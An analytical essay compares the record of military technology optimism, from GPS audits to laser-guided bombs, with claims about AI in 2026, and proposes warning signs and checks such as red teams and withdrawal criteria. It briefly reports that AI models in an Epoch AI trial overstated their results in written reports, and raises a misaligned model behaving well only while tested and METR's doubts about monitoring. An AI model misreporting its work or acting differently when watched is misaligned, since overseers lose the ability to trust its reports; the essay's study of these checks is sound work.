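A historian who looks for broken promises will find some, so it is fairer to count every war of a certain kind, whatever anyone promised about it. Hickman (2020), an Air Force major, reports such a count in *The Future of Warfare Will Continue to Be Human*, using the political scientist Stephen Biddle's data on 16 wars between 1956 and 1992. The technologically superior side won eight of them, and Hickman concludes that better technology predicts victory about as well as a coin toss.

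The count is a good answer to the charge of hand-picking, but it gives only a rough estimate of the true winning rate. Eight wins in 16 are compatible with a rate from about 25 to 75 per cent. The count also can't isolate the effect of technology. A country with worse weapons will usually avoid a war unless it has some other advantage, such as numbers, terrain or a greater willingness to take losses, and these can cancel out its opponent's technological advantage. And the period ends before most of the information-age doctrines appeared. Still, even if the true rate were 75 per cent, an official who treated superior equipment as a near guarantee of victory would have been overconfident.

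Hindsight can also favour the optimists. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* points out that people hear little about innovations that proved not worth the trouble. Guided bombs are famous partly because they lasted, so a list of famous weapons makes past optimism look more justified than it was.

The optimists were right that guided weapons would become standard, and some defenders object that this proves their case. Wirtz finds that the American system for finding and striking targets across a whole theatre of war became real but lost some of its appeal as a way to win wars by itself. The objection is a good reason to limit the argument to claims about outcomes.

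### The auditors who are supposed to have doubted GPS

Sceptics make mistakes too, but the critical 1977 audit of GPS mentioned earlier is a poor example, though a common one. GAO's *Comparison of the NAVSTAR Program with the Acquisition Plan* answered a senator's question about how closely recent programmes followed a new set of purchasing procedures, and found that NAVSTAR, as GPS was then known, followed them only slightly. The auditors wrote that they "did not evaluate the conclusions reached or decisions made". They also wrote that the system would meet the need for worldwide navigation in all weathers, and that an enemy would find it difficult to jam. Russian jammers have since defeated GPS-guided shells in Ukraine, so the audit's clearest mistake was to overestimate GPS's resistance to jamming.

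The auditors raised more serious doubts in later reports. GAO's *Status of the NAVSTAR Global Positioning System* (March 1977) noted that nobody had set performance requirements based on particular users' needs. GAO's *The NAVSTAR Global Positioning System* (1979) called the early test results "very promising" but found the rest of the case for GPS undocumented. Pentagon officials had told Congress in 1977 and 1978 that GPS could save more than $200 million a year, but could not produce documents to support the figure. Their cost estimate of $1.7 billion left out more than $2.5 billion for receivers, replacement satellites and launches.

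A year later the first phase of testing was over, and GAO's *NAVSTAR Should Improve the Effectiveness of Military Missions* (1980) reported that GPS was significantly more accurate than any existing navigation system. By then the services had identified missions that needed this accuracy. The auditors now put the cost through 2000 at $8.6 billion, far more than any savings. They also warned that problems with the Space Shuttle could delay full operation beyond 1987. The loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 did delay the launches, and GPS became fully operational in 1995.

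GPS had doubters in the 1970s, some of whom thought it would not work. The auditors accepted the claim that the device worked once tests supported it, and they were right about the savings. An official who followed their advice would have asked for a list of users and a full cost estimate, but would not have cancelled the programme.

The auditors did not foresee how valuable GPS would become, but neither did its supporters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Sensational Signal* credits GPS with creating a civilian market worth $30 billion a year. It also quotes General Richard Myers, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that when GPS was being developed "no one was talking about using it for bombing". That is an exaggeration, since in 1979 GAO had listed "all-weather weapons delivery" among its possible uses. But the auditors probably had in mind aircraft using GPS to reach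 their targets, a much less ambitious use than bombs that steer themselves.

### Amara's law

GPS arrived late and then exceeded expectations. That fits the futurist Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* applies this to weapons and explains the pattern by noting that early forecasts focus on direct uses, some of which fail, while indirect uses appear later and are harder to foresee. Kathleen Hicks, the former deputy secretary of defense, gave the example of electricity, which armed forces rarely use to electrocute the enemy but do use in radios, radar and computers.

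This explanation is plausible, but the law is hard to test in its usual form. Define the error of a forecast as:

error at time *t* = predicted effect at *t* − actual effect at *t*

Amara's law is that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The law doesn't define how long the short run lasts, so a believer can always answer a disappointment by saying that the long run has not arrived. The US Navy's rail gun, cancelled in 2021, could be a counterexample or a weapon ahead of its time. The usual examples of the law are also technologies that survived, which are the ones most likely to have exceeded their forecasts.

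A fair test would have to fix the sample and the dates in advance. Researchers could take every major weapons programme that Congress funded in the 1970s, including those it later cancelled, and compare the original forecasts with the results after five years and after thirty. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* suggests assessing a technology's promise from the first commitment of money until full operation, which is another possible definition of the short run. The main obstacle would be finding forecasts specific enough to score. Without such a test, Amara's law is a reasonable warning against two opposite mistakes, but it doesn't show which one people are making about AI in 2026.

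### The doubters AI has overtaken

Many people have underestimated AI even in the short run. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that this figure rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026, or roughly ten doublings in four years. In November METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and says that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase.

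Biddle warns that an exponential curve always seems to turn sharply upwards at its latest point, whichever year that is. According to Hickman, this is why military analysts who watched weapons grow deadlier repeatedly concluded that they were on the verge of a revolution, and an analyst in 1950 had as much reason to think so as one in 2020.

The same illusion can affect people who look at charts of AI progress. But exponential growth also crosses fixed thresholds that matter in practice. An employer can give a day's work to a model that completes 12-hour tasks, at least if someone checks the result, but not to one limited to 30-second tasks. The military analysts were right that weapons were becoming deadlier, but they misjudged the effect on wars because armies responded by dispersing and taking cover. The corresponding mistake about AI would be to predict its effects from its abilities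 alone. The doubters' bad record on AI's abilities does not show that others have avoided that mistake.

### Do the same pressures act on AI companies?

Military optimism grew out of competition for money, motivated reasoning and the distance between decision-makers and the people who run the tests. AI companies also compete for money, and they do much of the testing of their own products. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue that AI developers are also deciding how much risk is acceptable when armed forces use their models. They contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should measure a risk and leave society to decide how much of it to accept.

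Khlaaf and West also wrote that AI had a "lack of definable success" in military applications, which is no longer true after Maven's part in the war on Iran. But that doesn't affect their point about who sets the standards.

Outside review can check a company's claims about its own AI models. Anthropic stated that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their makers did not intend. In a review published on 20 October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards or training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk and, based on unpublished examples, thought the company's monitoring was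 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If the models are thought safe mainly because their abilities are limited, that conclusion will no longer hold as they improve, and METR itself finds that they are improving quickly. Yet the review also differs from the military cases in a way that favours the AI companies. An outside group saw unpublished evidence and published its criticism within months, whereas the public waited six years for a detailed official account of the F-117's accuracy.

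AI companies also have customers who can test some claims themselves. A programmer who finds that a model writes bad code can switch to another the same day, so competition discourages exaggeration about things users can check. It does much less to correct claims about safety or effects on a whole economy.

Even where the pressures are the same, it doesn't follow that a confident claim is false. Imagine that half of all projects succeed, and that managers speak confidently about 95 per cent of those that will succeed and 90 per cent of those that will fail. The chance that a confidently promoted project succeeds is then:

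0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51, or 51 per cent

The manager's confidence has raised the estimate by only one point. A listener should ignore it and look for better evidence, but has no reason to expect failure. GPS, for example, worked even though its promoters exaggerated its savings.

### How soon the evidence arrives

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library of mathematics, reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November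 2026) that they had certified the proof on 21 November, after several independent checks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but others could check the proof without trusting the company. People still had to confirm that the statement at the top of the proof was the Riemann hypothesis, which is a far smaller job than reading the proof.

A claim about war has none of these advantages. The test may come decades later and happens only once, the evidence is incomplete, and the enemy is trying to make the claim false. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes a military system that learned to recognise people from the way they move. A squad of marines evaded it by hiding under cardboard boxes, holding a small tree in front of them and turning somersaults for more than 1,000 feet. The system may have been excellent at recognising people who walked normally, but its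 score on them did not predict whether it would recognise people turning somersaults.

Civilian claims about AI fall between the proof and the war:

| Claim | When good evidence arrives | What remains uncertain | Does anyone resist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formal proof is correct | Hours or days | Whether it proves the intended statement | No |
| A program works | Minutes for tests, months in use | Faults that the tests miss | Only if someone attacks it |
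| An AI can do original research | Weeks or months | Whether one success will be repeated | No |
| AI makes an economy more productive | Years | What would have happened without it | Rarely |
| A powerful model is safe | Perhaps only after a failure | How it behaves outside the tests | Misusers, and possibly the model |
| AI wins a war | Years or decades | What would have happened without it | Always |

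The fastest progress has come where evidence is quick and clear. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, report that the best models took six months to go from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. Forecasts of such scores can also be checked quickly. When researchers released Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, the best model scored 8.3 per cent. The researchers thought it plausible that models would pass 50 per cent by the end of 2025. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* gives the best score as 48.4 per cent in February 2026. The forecast was slightly too optimistic, but anyone could measure the error, and it was much smaller than the error in most military promises.

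Results are weaker where success is harder to verify. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two trials in which AI agents tried to answer the central question of an unpublished paper and its authors judged the result. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of research.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar trial by Epoch AI, this one with a numerical score. Models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. The comparison is harsh because Epoch AI chose a human project that had already succeeded, and most human teams given the same task would probably fall short too. More troubling, the models overstated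 their results in their written reports. Nobody's budget or career depended on those reports, so exaggeration in AI research can arise without the institutional pressures described above. Epoch AI could detect it because it had measured the gains separately.

A good score can also hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) consists of 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When the researchers counted a success only if a model was right every time, on repeated tries and on close variants of the question, the average fell to 86 per cent. If the models had always failed the same groups of questions and passed the rest, this stricter rule would not have lowered their scores. The researchers built the test from questions that some model had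 already got wrong, so it probably makes models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general. But small error rates matter in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only about half the time, if the errors are independent and nothing corrects them:

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

The evidence from ordinary office work is mixed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The two leading models earned 65 per cent of the marks on average. In an earlier, smaller attempt, AI had failed every task, and the researcher had expected that to change by the end of the decade. Progress has been quick, but the score overstates how much of the job the models can do, because someone still has to find and fix what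 they got wrong. Hong and colleagues explain that scores on standard tests run ahead of AI's economic effects because test designers choose tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train their models for the test.

Even claims about ability may become harder to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of METR conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One likely reason is cost, since testers may have to pay a skilled person to work on a task for a month to learn that it takes that long.

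### Lindsay's argument about institutions

The political scientist Jon Lindsay reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, written in the early days of ChatGPT, he divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. AI makes prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. A weather program can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet. In business, institutions supply both the data and the judgement. Companies share technical standards, courts enforce contracts, and managers mostly agree on what they want.

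War breaks down this order. The enemy hides and lies, while allies, generals and politicians disagree about the aim. Lindsay goes through eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell had proposed for successful machine learning. A suitable task has:

- well-defined inputs and outputs
- plenty of data
- clear feedback on an agreed goal
- no long chains of reasoning
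- no need to explain each decision in detail
- some tolerance of error
- a problem that changes slowly
- no need for physical skill

Lindsay finds that war usually meets only the condition that errors be tolerable. If AI speeds up the fighting, the problem will also change faster, which makes it less suitable for AI. Opponents will corrupt the data or move the conflict to places the software wasn't trained for. He therefore expects AI to do best in the parts of military life that most resemble peace, such as logistics, administration and intelligence analysis.

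Part of this is out of date. Lindsay described the AI of his time as automated prediction, and some of the eight conditions fit older systems, which learned one task from labelled examples. Current models can follow very long chains of reasoning, as Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows, and can often do a new task without a dataset made for it. Armed forces also impose order on parts of combat, as they did with target databases and approval procedures in the war on Iran.

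Lindsay anticipated some of this. He wrote that doctrine and standard procedures can make combat tasks orderly enough for AI, and he would presumably say they had done so for targeting. But that answer could make his theory impossible to refute, because any task could be called orderly after AI succeeds at it or disorderly after AI fails. To avoid this, researchers would have to score how well tasks met his conditions before anyone deployed the software, then check whether the scores predicted the results.

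His points about feedback and judgement have lasted better than his point about reasoning. Maven could rank targets in Iran, but the ranking did not show whether striking them would reopen the Strait of Hormuz. A more capable model might give excellent advice on that question, but its users would still have no quick way to distinguish that advice from advice that only sounded good.

### Which AI claims the record bears on

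The military record is most relevant to the claim that AI will make wars short or decisive, because the institutions are the same, evidence arrives just as slowly, and the enemy is just as free to adapt. It is almost as relevant to claims that a particular AI system will work in combat, because good results against passive targets have often failed to predict results against active ones.

The military record is much less relevant to claims about what a model can do in a test that outsiders can repeat. Military devices often worked as promised, and people who dismissed AI's abilities have repeatedly been wrong. To find out whether a model can prove a theorem, people can check the proof, and the history of bombing adds no evidence.

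The military record is a partial guide to civilian promises about productivity and safety. The argument about incentives applies to both, since companies profit from favourable claims that customers can't easily check. The argument about a resisting enemy mostly doesn't apply to productivity, but it does apply to safety, because people will try to misuse a model and a misaligned model might behave well only while someone is testing it.

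The military record is hardest to apply to the claim that whoever leads in AI will stay ahead. Rivals have usually copied or countered new weapons, which is a reason to doubt the claim. According to Wirtz, Gray predicted in 1996 that military technology based on commercial products would spread especially fast, and AI seems to be spreading this way. Mantell and Stewart report that the best model anyone can download scores about as well on cybersecurity as the leading closed models did six or seven months earlier. But if AI is already speeding up AI research, a six-month lead could grow instead of shrinking. Bombsights and guided missiles did not help design their successors, so the military record offers no precedent for this, and anyone who expects a lasting lead needs evidence from AI itself.

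## Warning signs for current AI adoption, and how well they discriminate

Failed doctrines left traces that outsiders could have seen at the time in budgets, organisation charts, test plans and press statements. Seven such signs recur in the cases, and anyone can look for them in AI programmes now. But some of them also appeared in programmes that succeeded, so finding one does not prove that a programme will fail.

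### Seven signs

People who promote a programme may report how busy it is instead of what it achieves, as the Seventh Air Force did with its counts of trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Readers can check for this by asking whether a published figure could rise while the programme did no good. The usage figures for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial AI models for its staff, fail this check because they don't show whether anyone's work improved. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes an official who said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used the portal, about half a million of them nearly every day. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported another official's figure, which was higher for a single week than the first official's total to date. The two officials must have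 counted different things or used figures of different ages.

The Pentagon has measured its safeguards in the same way. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), a post on the blog Bureaucracy Times about GAO's October audit, reports that by April the department had finished 35 of the 64 tasks (55 per cent) in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. Its target for the previous September was 76 per cent. The AI office counted finished tasks but had no measure of whether they had made any system more trustworthy. GAO also found that 11 civilian agencies reported 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. These counts show that adoption is growing but not what it has achieved.

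If the organisers of a test publish its rules, readers can easily check whether the opponent was free to choose its own moves and win. In Millennium Challenge 2002, the opponent was not. The evidence for military AI is mixed. The planning trial at Nellis had no enemy, but marines have been free to fool a recognition system, and Iran was a real opponent. Ender's Foundry, a priority project in the Department of War's January strategy, is meant to improve simulation so that American forces stay ahead of adversaries with AI. It will help if the simulated adversaries are allowed to win. Most civilian uses of AI have no opponent, so for them this warning sign matters mainly in security and safety.

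An organisation chart shows whether the people who judge a programme also run it, as they did when the Patriot's programme office helped to score the missile's interceptions in 1991. In military AI this sign is clearly present. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon's Responsible AI division, which is supposed to test AI, also had the job of streamlining the rules that slow AI adoption. Meanwhile the independent office that oversees operational tests has shrunk. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office went from overseeing 265 programmes to 173 in a year and closed its directorate for emerging technologies. Some of the 92 programmes removed had finished testing or lost their funding, so the drop overstates the loss of oversight.

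Civilian AI developers also test their own products, but outsiders such as METR have begun to check them. The US standards agency, NIST, has set up another check. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it will grade models on exclusive data. Unseen data are valuable because developers cannot train a model for the test.

If nobody has defined failure in advance, supporters can explain away any result, as British tank enthusiasts did after losing exercises in the 1920s and 1930s. An outsider can ask for the document that defines failure and check that it was written before the test. Hegseth gave his priority projects a deadline for their first demonstrations but published no standard for them to meet. He also ordered measures of "deployment velocity", and a useless tool would score well on these if it arrived quickly. Civilian researchers often do better. Epoch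 AI, for instance, scored models' training methods against the gain a human method had already achieved. Civilian buyers may find it harder. Officials at five federal agencies, including the Pentagon, told GAO that early testing and continuous evaluation were a challenge in buying AI.

Budgets, staff numbers and training hours show whether a force is cutting an older capability before it has proved the new one. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* gives the example of Germany in the Second World War, which took resources from proven programmes to build V-2 missiles and jet fighters that could not make up for the loss. There is no clear case of this yet in military AI. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon cut its civilian workforce by more than 78,000, or about 10 per cent, in 2025 without consistently analysing the effects. However, it made the cuts through a hiring freeze and resignations,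 and MeriTalk's account does not connect them with AI.

Some promoters treat a device's success as evidence of how wars will turn out, as Colonel Warden did when he argued that accurate bombs brought certainty to war. A reader can check for this by comparing what the evidence measured with what the speaker promised. In 2024 General James Rainey, then head of the Army command responsible for modernisation, said the present period was as significant as the nuclear arms race and perhaps the Industrial Revolution. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, which quotes him, also lists military AI that works, but its examples are much narrower than his claim. They include satellites that detect missile launches earlier, a receiver that identifies enemy radars and a program that searches policy documents. People make the same inference in civilian life when they treat a model's test score as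 a forecast of its effect on the economy.

Finally, promoters may answer every objection by pointing to the next version, as the controllers of Unified Vision did when they gave the American side credit for future sensors. An outsider can keep a dated list of objections and repeat the same test on each new version. The sign is common in military AI. General Claude, for example, said that later software would take the weather into account. But promoters of AI have often been right about the next version. In August 2026 Kane and Chaudhry cited a test in which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. That test dates from the spring of 2025, so its figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

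### Testing the signs on two successes

A list of warning signs drawn from failures will naturally fit those failures. In *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part II*, Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2023) warn officers that if they study only successful innovations, they will miss the lessons of the more numerous failures. Studying only failures is just as misleading, because it can't show which warning signs the successes shared. GPS and laser-guided bombs are useful checks on the list because both worked and stayed in service.

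| Sign | GPS | Laser-guided bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Activity counted instead of results | No: testers measured accuracy | No: early combat trials measured misses and hits |
| No free opponent | Probably, in the early accuracy tests | No: the trials took place in a war |
| Assessors own the programme | Largely, though auditors reviewed it | Yes: the Air Force counted its own hits |
| No failure criterion | Largely: in 1977 it had no requirements based on users' needs | Unclear |
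| Older capability cut early | No | No |
| Device result cited for an outcome | Partly: officials could not document the savings they promised | Yes, especially after 1991 |
| Objections answered with the next version | Yes: lighter receivers came later | Yes: GPS-guided bombs later dealt with cloud |

Three of the signs look weak on this evidence because they also appeared in successes. Both successes had assessors with a stake in the result and relied on later versions to fix real faults, and GPS went ahead without a clear definition of failure. Cutting older capabilities early looks like a better warning sign, because both successes kept theirs for some time. The United States closed Omega, an older worldwide radio navigation system, only in 1997, two years after GPS became fully operational. In 1991 unguided bombs still made up about four fifths of the tonnage dropped on each destroyed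 target.

One warning sign, citing a device's success as evidence for a claim about outcomes, needs separate treatment. Laser-guided bombs worked as devices but didn't bring the quick victory people hoped for, so the sign was a good warning about the promises built on the bombs but not about the bombs themselves. Anyone using the list has to decide first whether the claim in doubt is about the device or the outcome.

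The value of a sign depends on how much more often it appears in failures than in successes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a sign appears in 90 per cent of failures and 60 per cent of successes, and that an observer starts with an even chance that a programme will fail. If the sign is present, the chance of failure becomes:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60, or 60 per cent

That is a small change for a sign that nearly every failure displays. Its absence would be much more informative, since only 10 per cent of failures and 40 per cent of successes lack it:

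0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.20, or 20 per cent

A rarer sign, by contrast, can be more informative when present than when absent. If 30 per cent of failures but only 5 per cent of successes involved cutting an older capability too early, seeing such a cut would raise the chance of failure from 50 to about 86 per cent. Not seeing one would lower it only to about 42 per cent, because most failures lack the sign too. Future Combat Systems, for example, failed although the Army had kept its heavy tanks.

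The seven signs are unlikely to be independent, so adding them up would probably overstate the risk of failure. A service that judges its own programme can also choose an easy opponent, leave failure undefined and publish flattering counts, so four signs may have a single cause. Seven independent signs, each as weak as the first one in this illustration, would together raise an even chance of failure to about 94 per cent. In the extreme case where all seven always appear together, seeing them all would raise it only to 60 per cent, the same as seeing one.

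Two successes are also far too few to give meaningful percentages. To measure the signs properly, researchers could draw past programmes at random and have people score each one from documents written before its outcome was known. They would also need to define success. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* lists as a success an Air Force programme that predicts part failures in more than 3,000 aircraft. Yet GAO found in 2022 that the services did not consistently measure the results of predictive maintenance. So either the programme is another success that showed a warning sign, or nobody has yet established that it succeeded.

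The most worrying sign for military AI is the reliance on user counts, because neither GPS nor laser-guided bombs showed it in their early tests. The overlap between assessors and promoters is better documented but less informative. These signs justify asking the Pentagon for results, which would be far better evidence than any of the signs, but they don't justify a forecast that military AI will fail.

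### Remedies and their costs

Staged funding releases money in steps and stops a programme that misses a technical standard. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* recommends this approach because it limits how much a service can lose on an unproven idea. However, a badly chosen standard can stop a good programme. If Congress had required proof of the promised savings in 1979, it would have cancelled GPS, whereas a standard based on navigational accuracy would have let the programme continue. Each release of money should therefore depend on something that testers can measure by then. Staged funding also gives managers a reason to tune the system for the next demonstration, as happened with DARPA's self-driving scout.

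An independent red team, whose job is to find faults in a plan, can sometimes save money before any test. The Airborne Laser, carried in a converted Boeing 747, was meant to shoot down missiles soon after launch. Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, rejected the idea because a fleet of these aircraft would have had to circle slowly inside enemy airspace. A red team could have raised that objection before anyone built the laser.

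Red teams and independent testers cost little compared with the programmes they check. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year by cutting the operational test office (DOT&E), which is less than a tenth of one per cent of the $384.3 billion that the Pentagon has for developing and buying equipment in 2026. Expertise is harder to supply than money. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff say they have had to take on more programmes, or programmes they lack the knowledge to judge. Some warnings about the cuts were too gloomy. CBS News reported a former director's warning that 30 people would struggle with the office's duties, especially its annual report. The office still published its *2025 Annual Report*, though that does not show how closely its staff could examine each weapon.

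Decentralised trials let many units try cheap versions of an idea and keep what works. In Vietnam, American soldiers bolted scavenged armour and machine guns onto trucks to protect convoys. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* estimates that work driven by local units receives less than 1 per cent of the Pentagon's equipment and research money. Harper reports that GenAI.mil's users had built 100,000 software agents by the spring, so the platform could support a huge trial of this kind. But scattered trials can fail to produce anything useful. Jensen and colleagues describe how France experimented with radar between the world wars without settling on one approach, while Britain connected its radars to its air defences. Somebody has to record which of the 100,000 agents helped, then spread those more widely. Local trials also don't suit warships or satellites, which are too expensive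 to build in many versions.

To maintain their fallback skills, staff need to plan some operations without AI, just as a navigator might practise without GPS. This takes training time and means paying for two methods at once. It is also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's order to review the funding of exercises that make little use of AI. Organisers could start an exercise with AI and switch it off halfway through, which would meet Hegseth's requirement and show how well the staff coped without the software.

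Publishing test results lets outsiders check a claim and helps other buyers avoid repeating a mistake. In military work, it may also reveal a system's weaknesses to an enemy, and managers who fear embarrassment may run fewer tests. The Pentagon could reduce both problems by publishing the number of tests, their rules and the overall pass rate, and giving the details only to Congress and the auditors.

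A withdrawal criterion, written when a service adopts a system, defines the performance at which it will stop using it. For a program that recognises missiles, the criterion might be:

*Withdraw the program if, in a monthly sample of 200 identifications made with at least 90 per cent confidence, fewer than 160 are correct.*

A program that was actually right 90 per cent of the time would almost never fail this test by bad luck, while one that was right 25 per cent of the time would fail in its first month. The main drawback is the work of finding out which identifications were correct, which may be impossible for some targets in wartime. A fixed threshold can also become unsuitable when the enemy or the mission changes, so commanders need a way to revise it openly. Hegseth has adopted part of this approach, since his measures of usage and mission impact are also supposed to be used to decide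 which AI systems to drop.

### The objection that checks cause delay

Supporters of rapid adoption think the Pentagon has been too careful with AI. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, has stressed that the department historically deployed too little AI. In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was arguing that troops are safer with a new weapon that has some faults than with an old one that can't do the job. This can be true, and Ciocca and colleagues also worry about too little tolerance of failure.

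The two successes support the objection less than one might expect. Laser-guided bombs took almost twenty years to gain full acceptance, even though their combat trials had gone well, and there is little sign that the auditors' questions delayed GPS. In both cases, good test results were among the strongest arguments for moving faster.

Insufficient testing has also harmed troops. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by a watchdog group, reports that Congress created the operational test office after a series of failures, including deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle in combat. So far nobody has shown similar harm from the recent cuts. GAO reported a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify one that had. Such cases may take years to appear, and a smaller test office is less likely to find them.

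How long a check takes depends heavily on when it begins. In its December 2025 report on weapons testing, GAO recommended that testers help plan a purchase from the start, test in repeated small rounds and listen to users throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Its test office, DOT&E, has similarly said that AI is too complex to test adequately in dedicated operational tests alone. Earlier tests take staff time but can shorten the wait at the end, because engineers can fix a fault before the design depends on it.

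The remedies also differ in how much they delay a system's first use. Stop points and red-team trials can delay it by months, while publishing results and continuing to practice older skills need not delay it at all. A withdrawal criterion takes perhaps a few days to write, so the Pentagon could attach one to every new model and still meet the 30-day rule.
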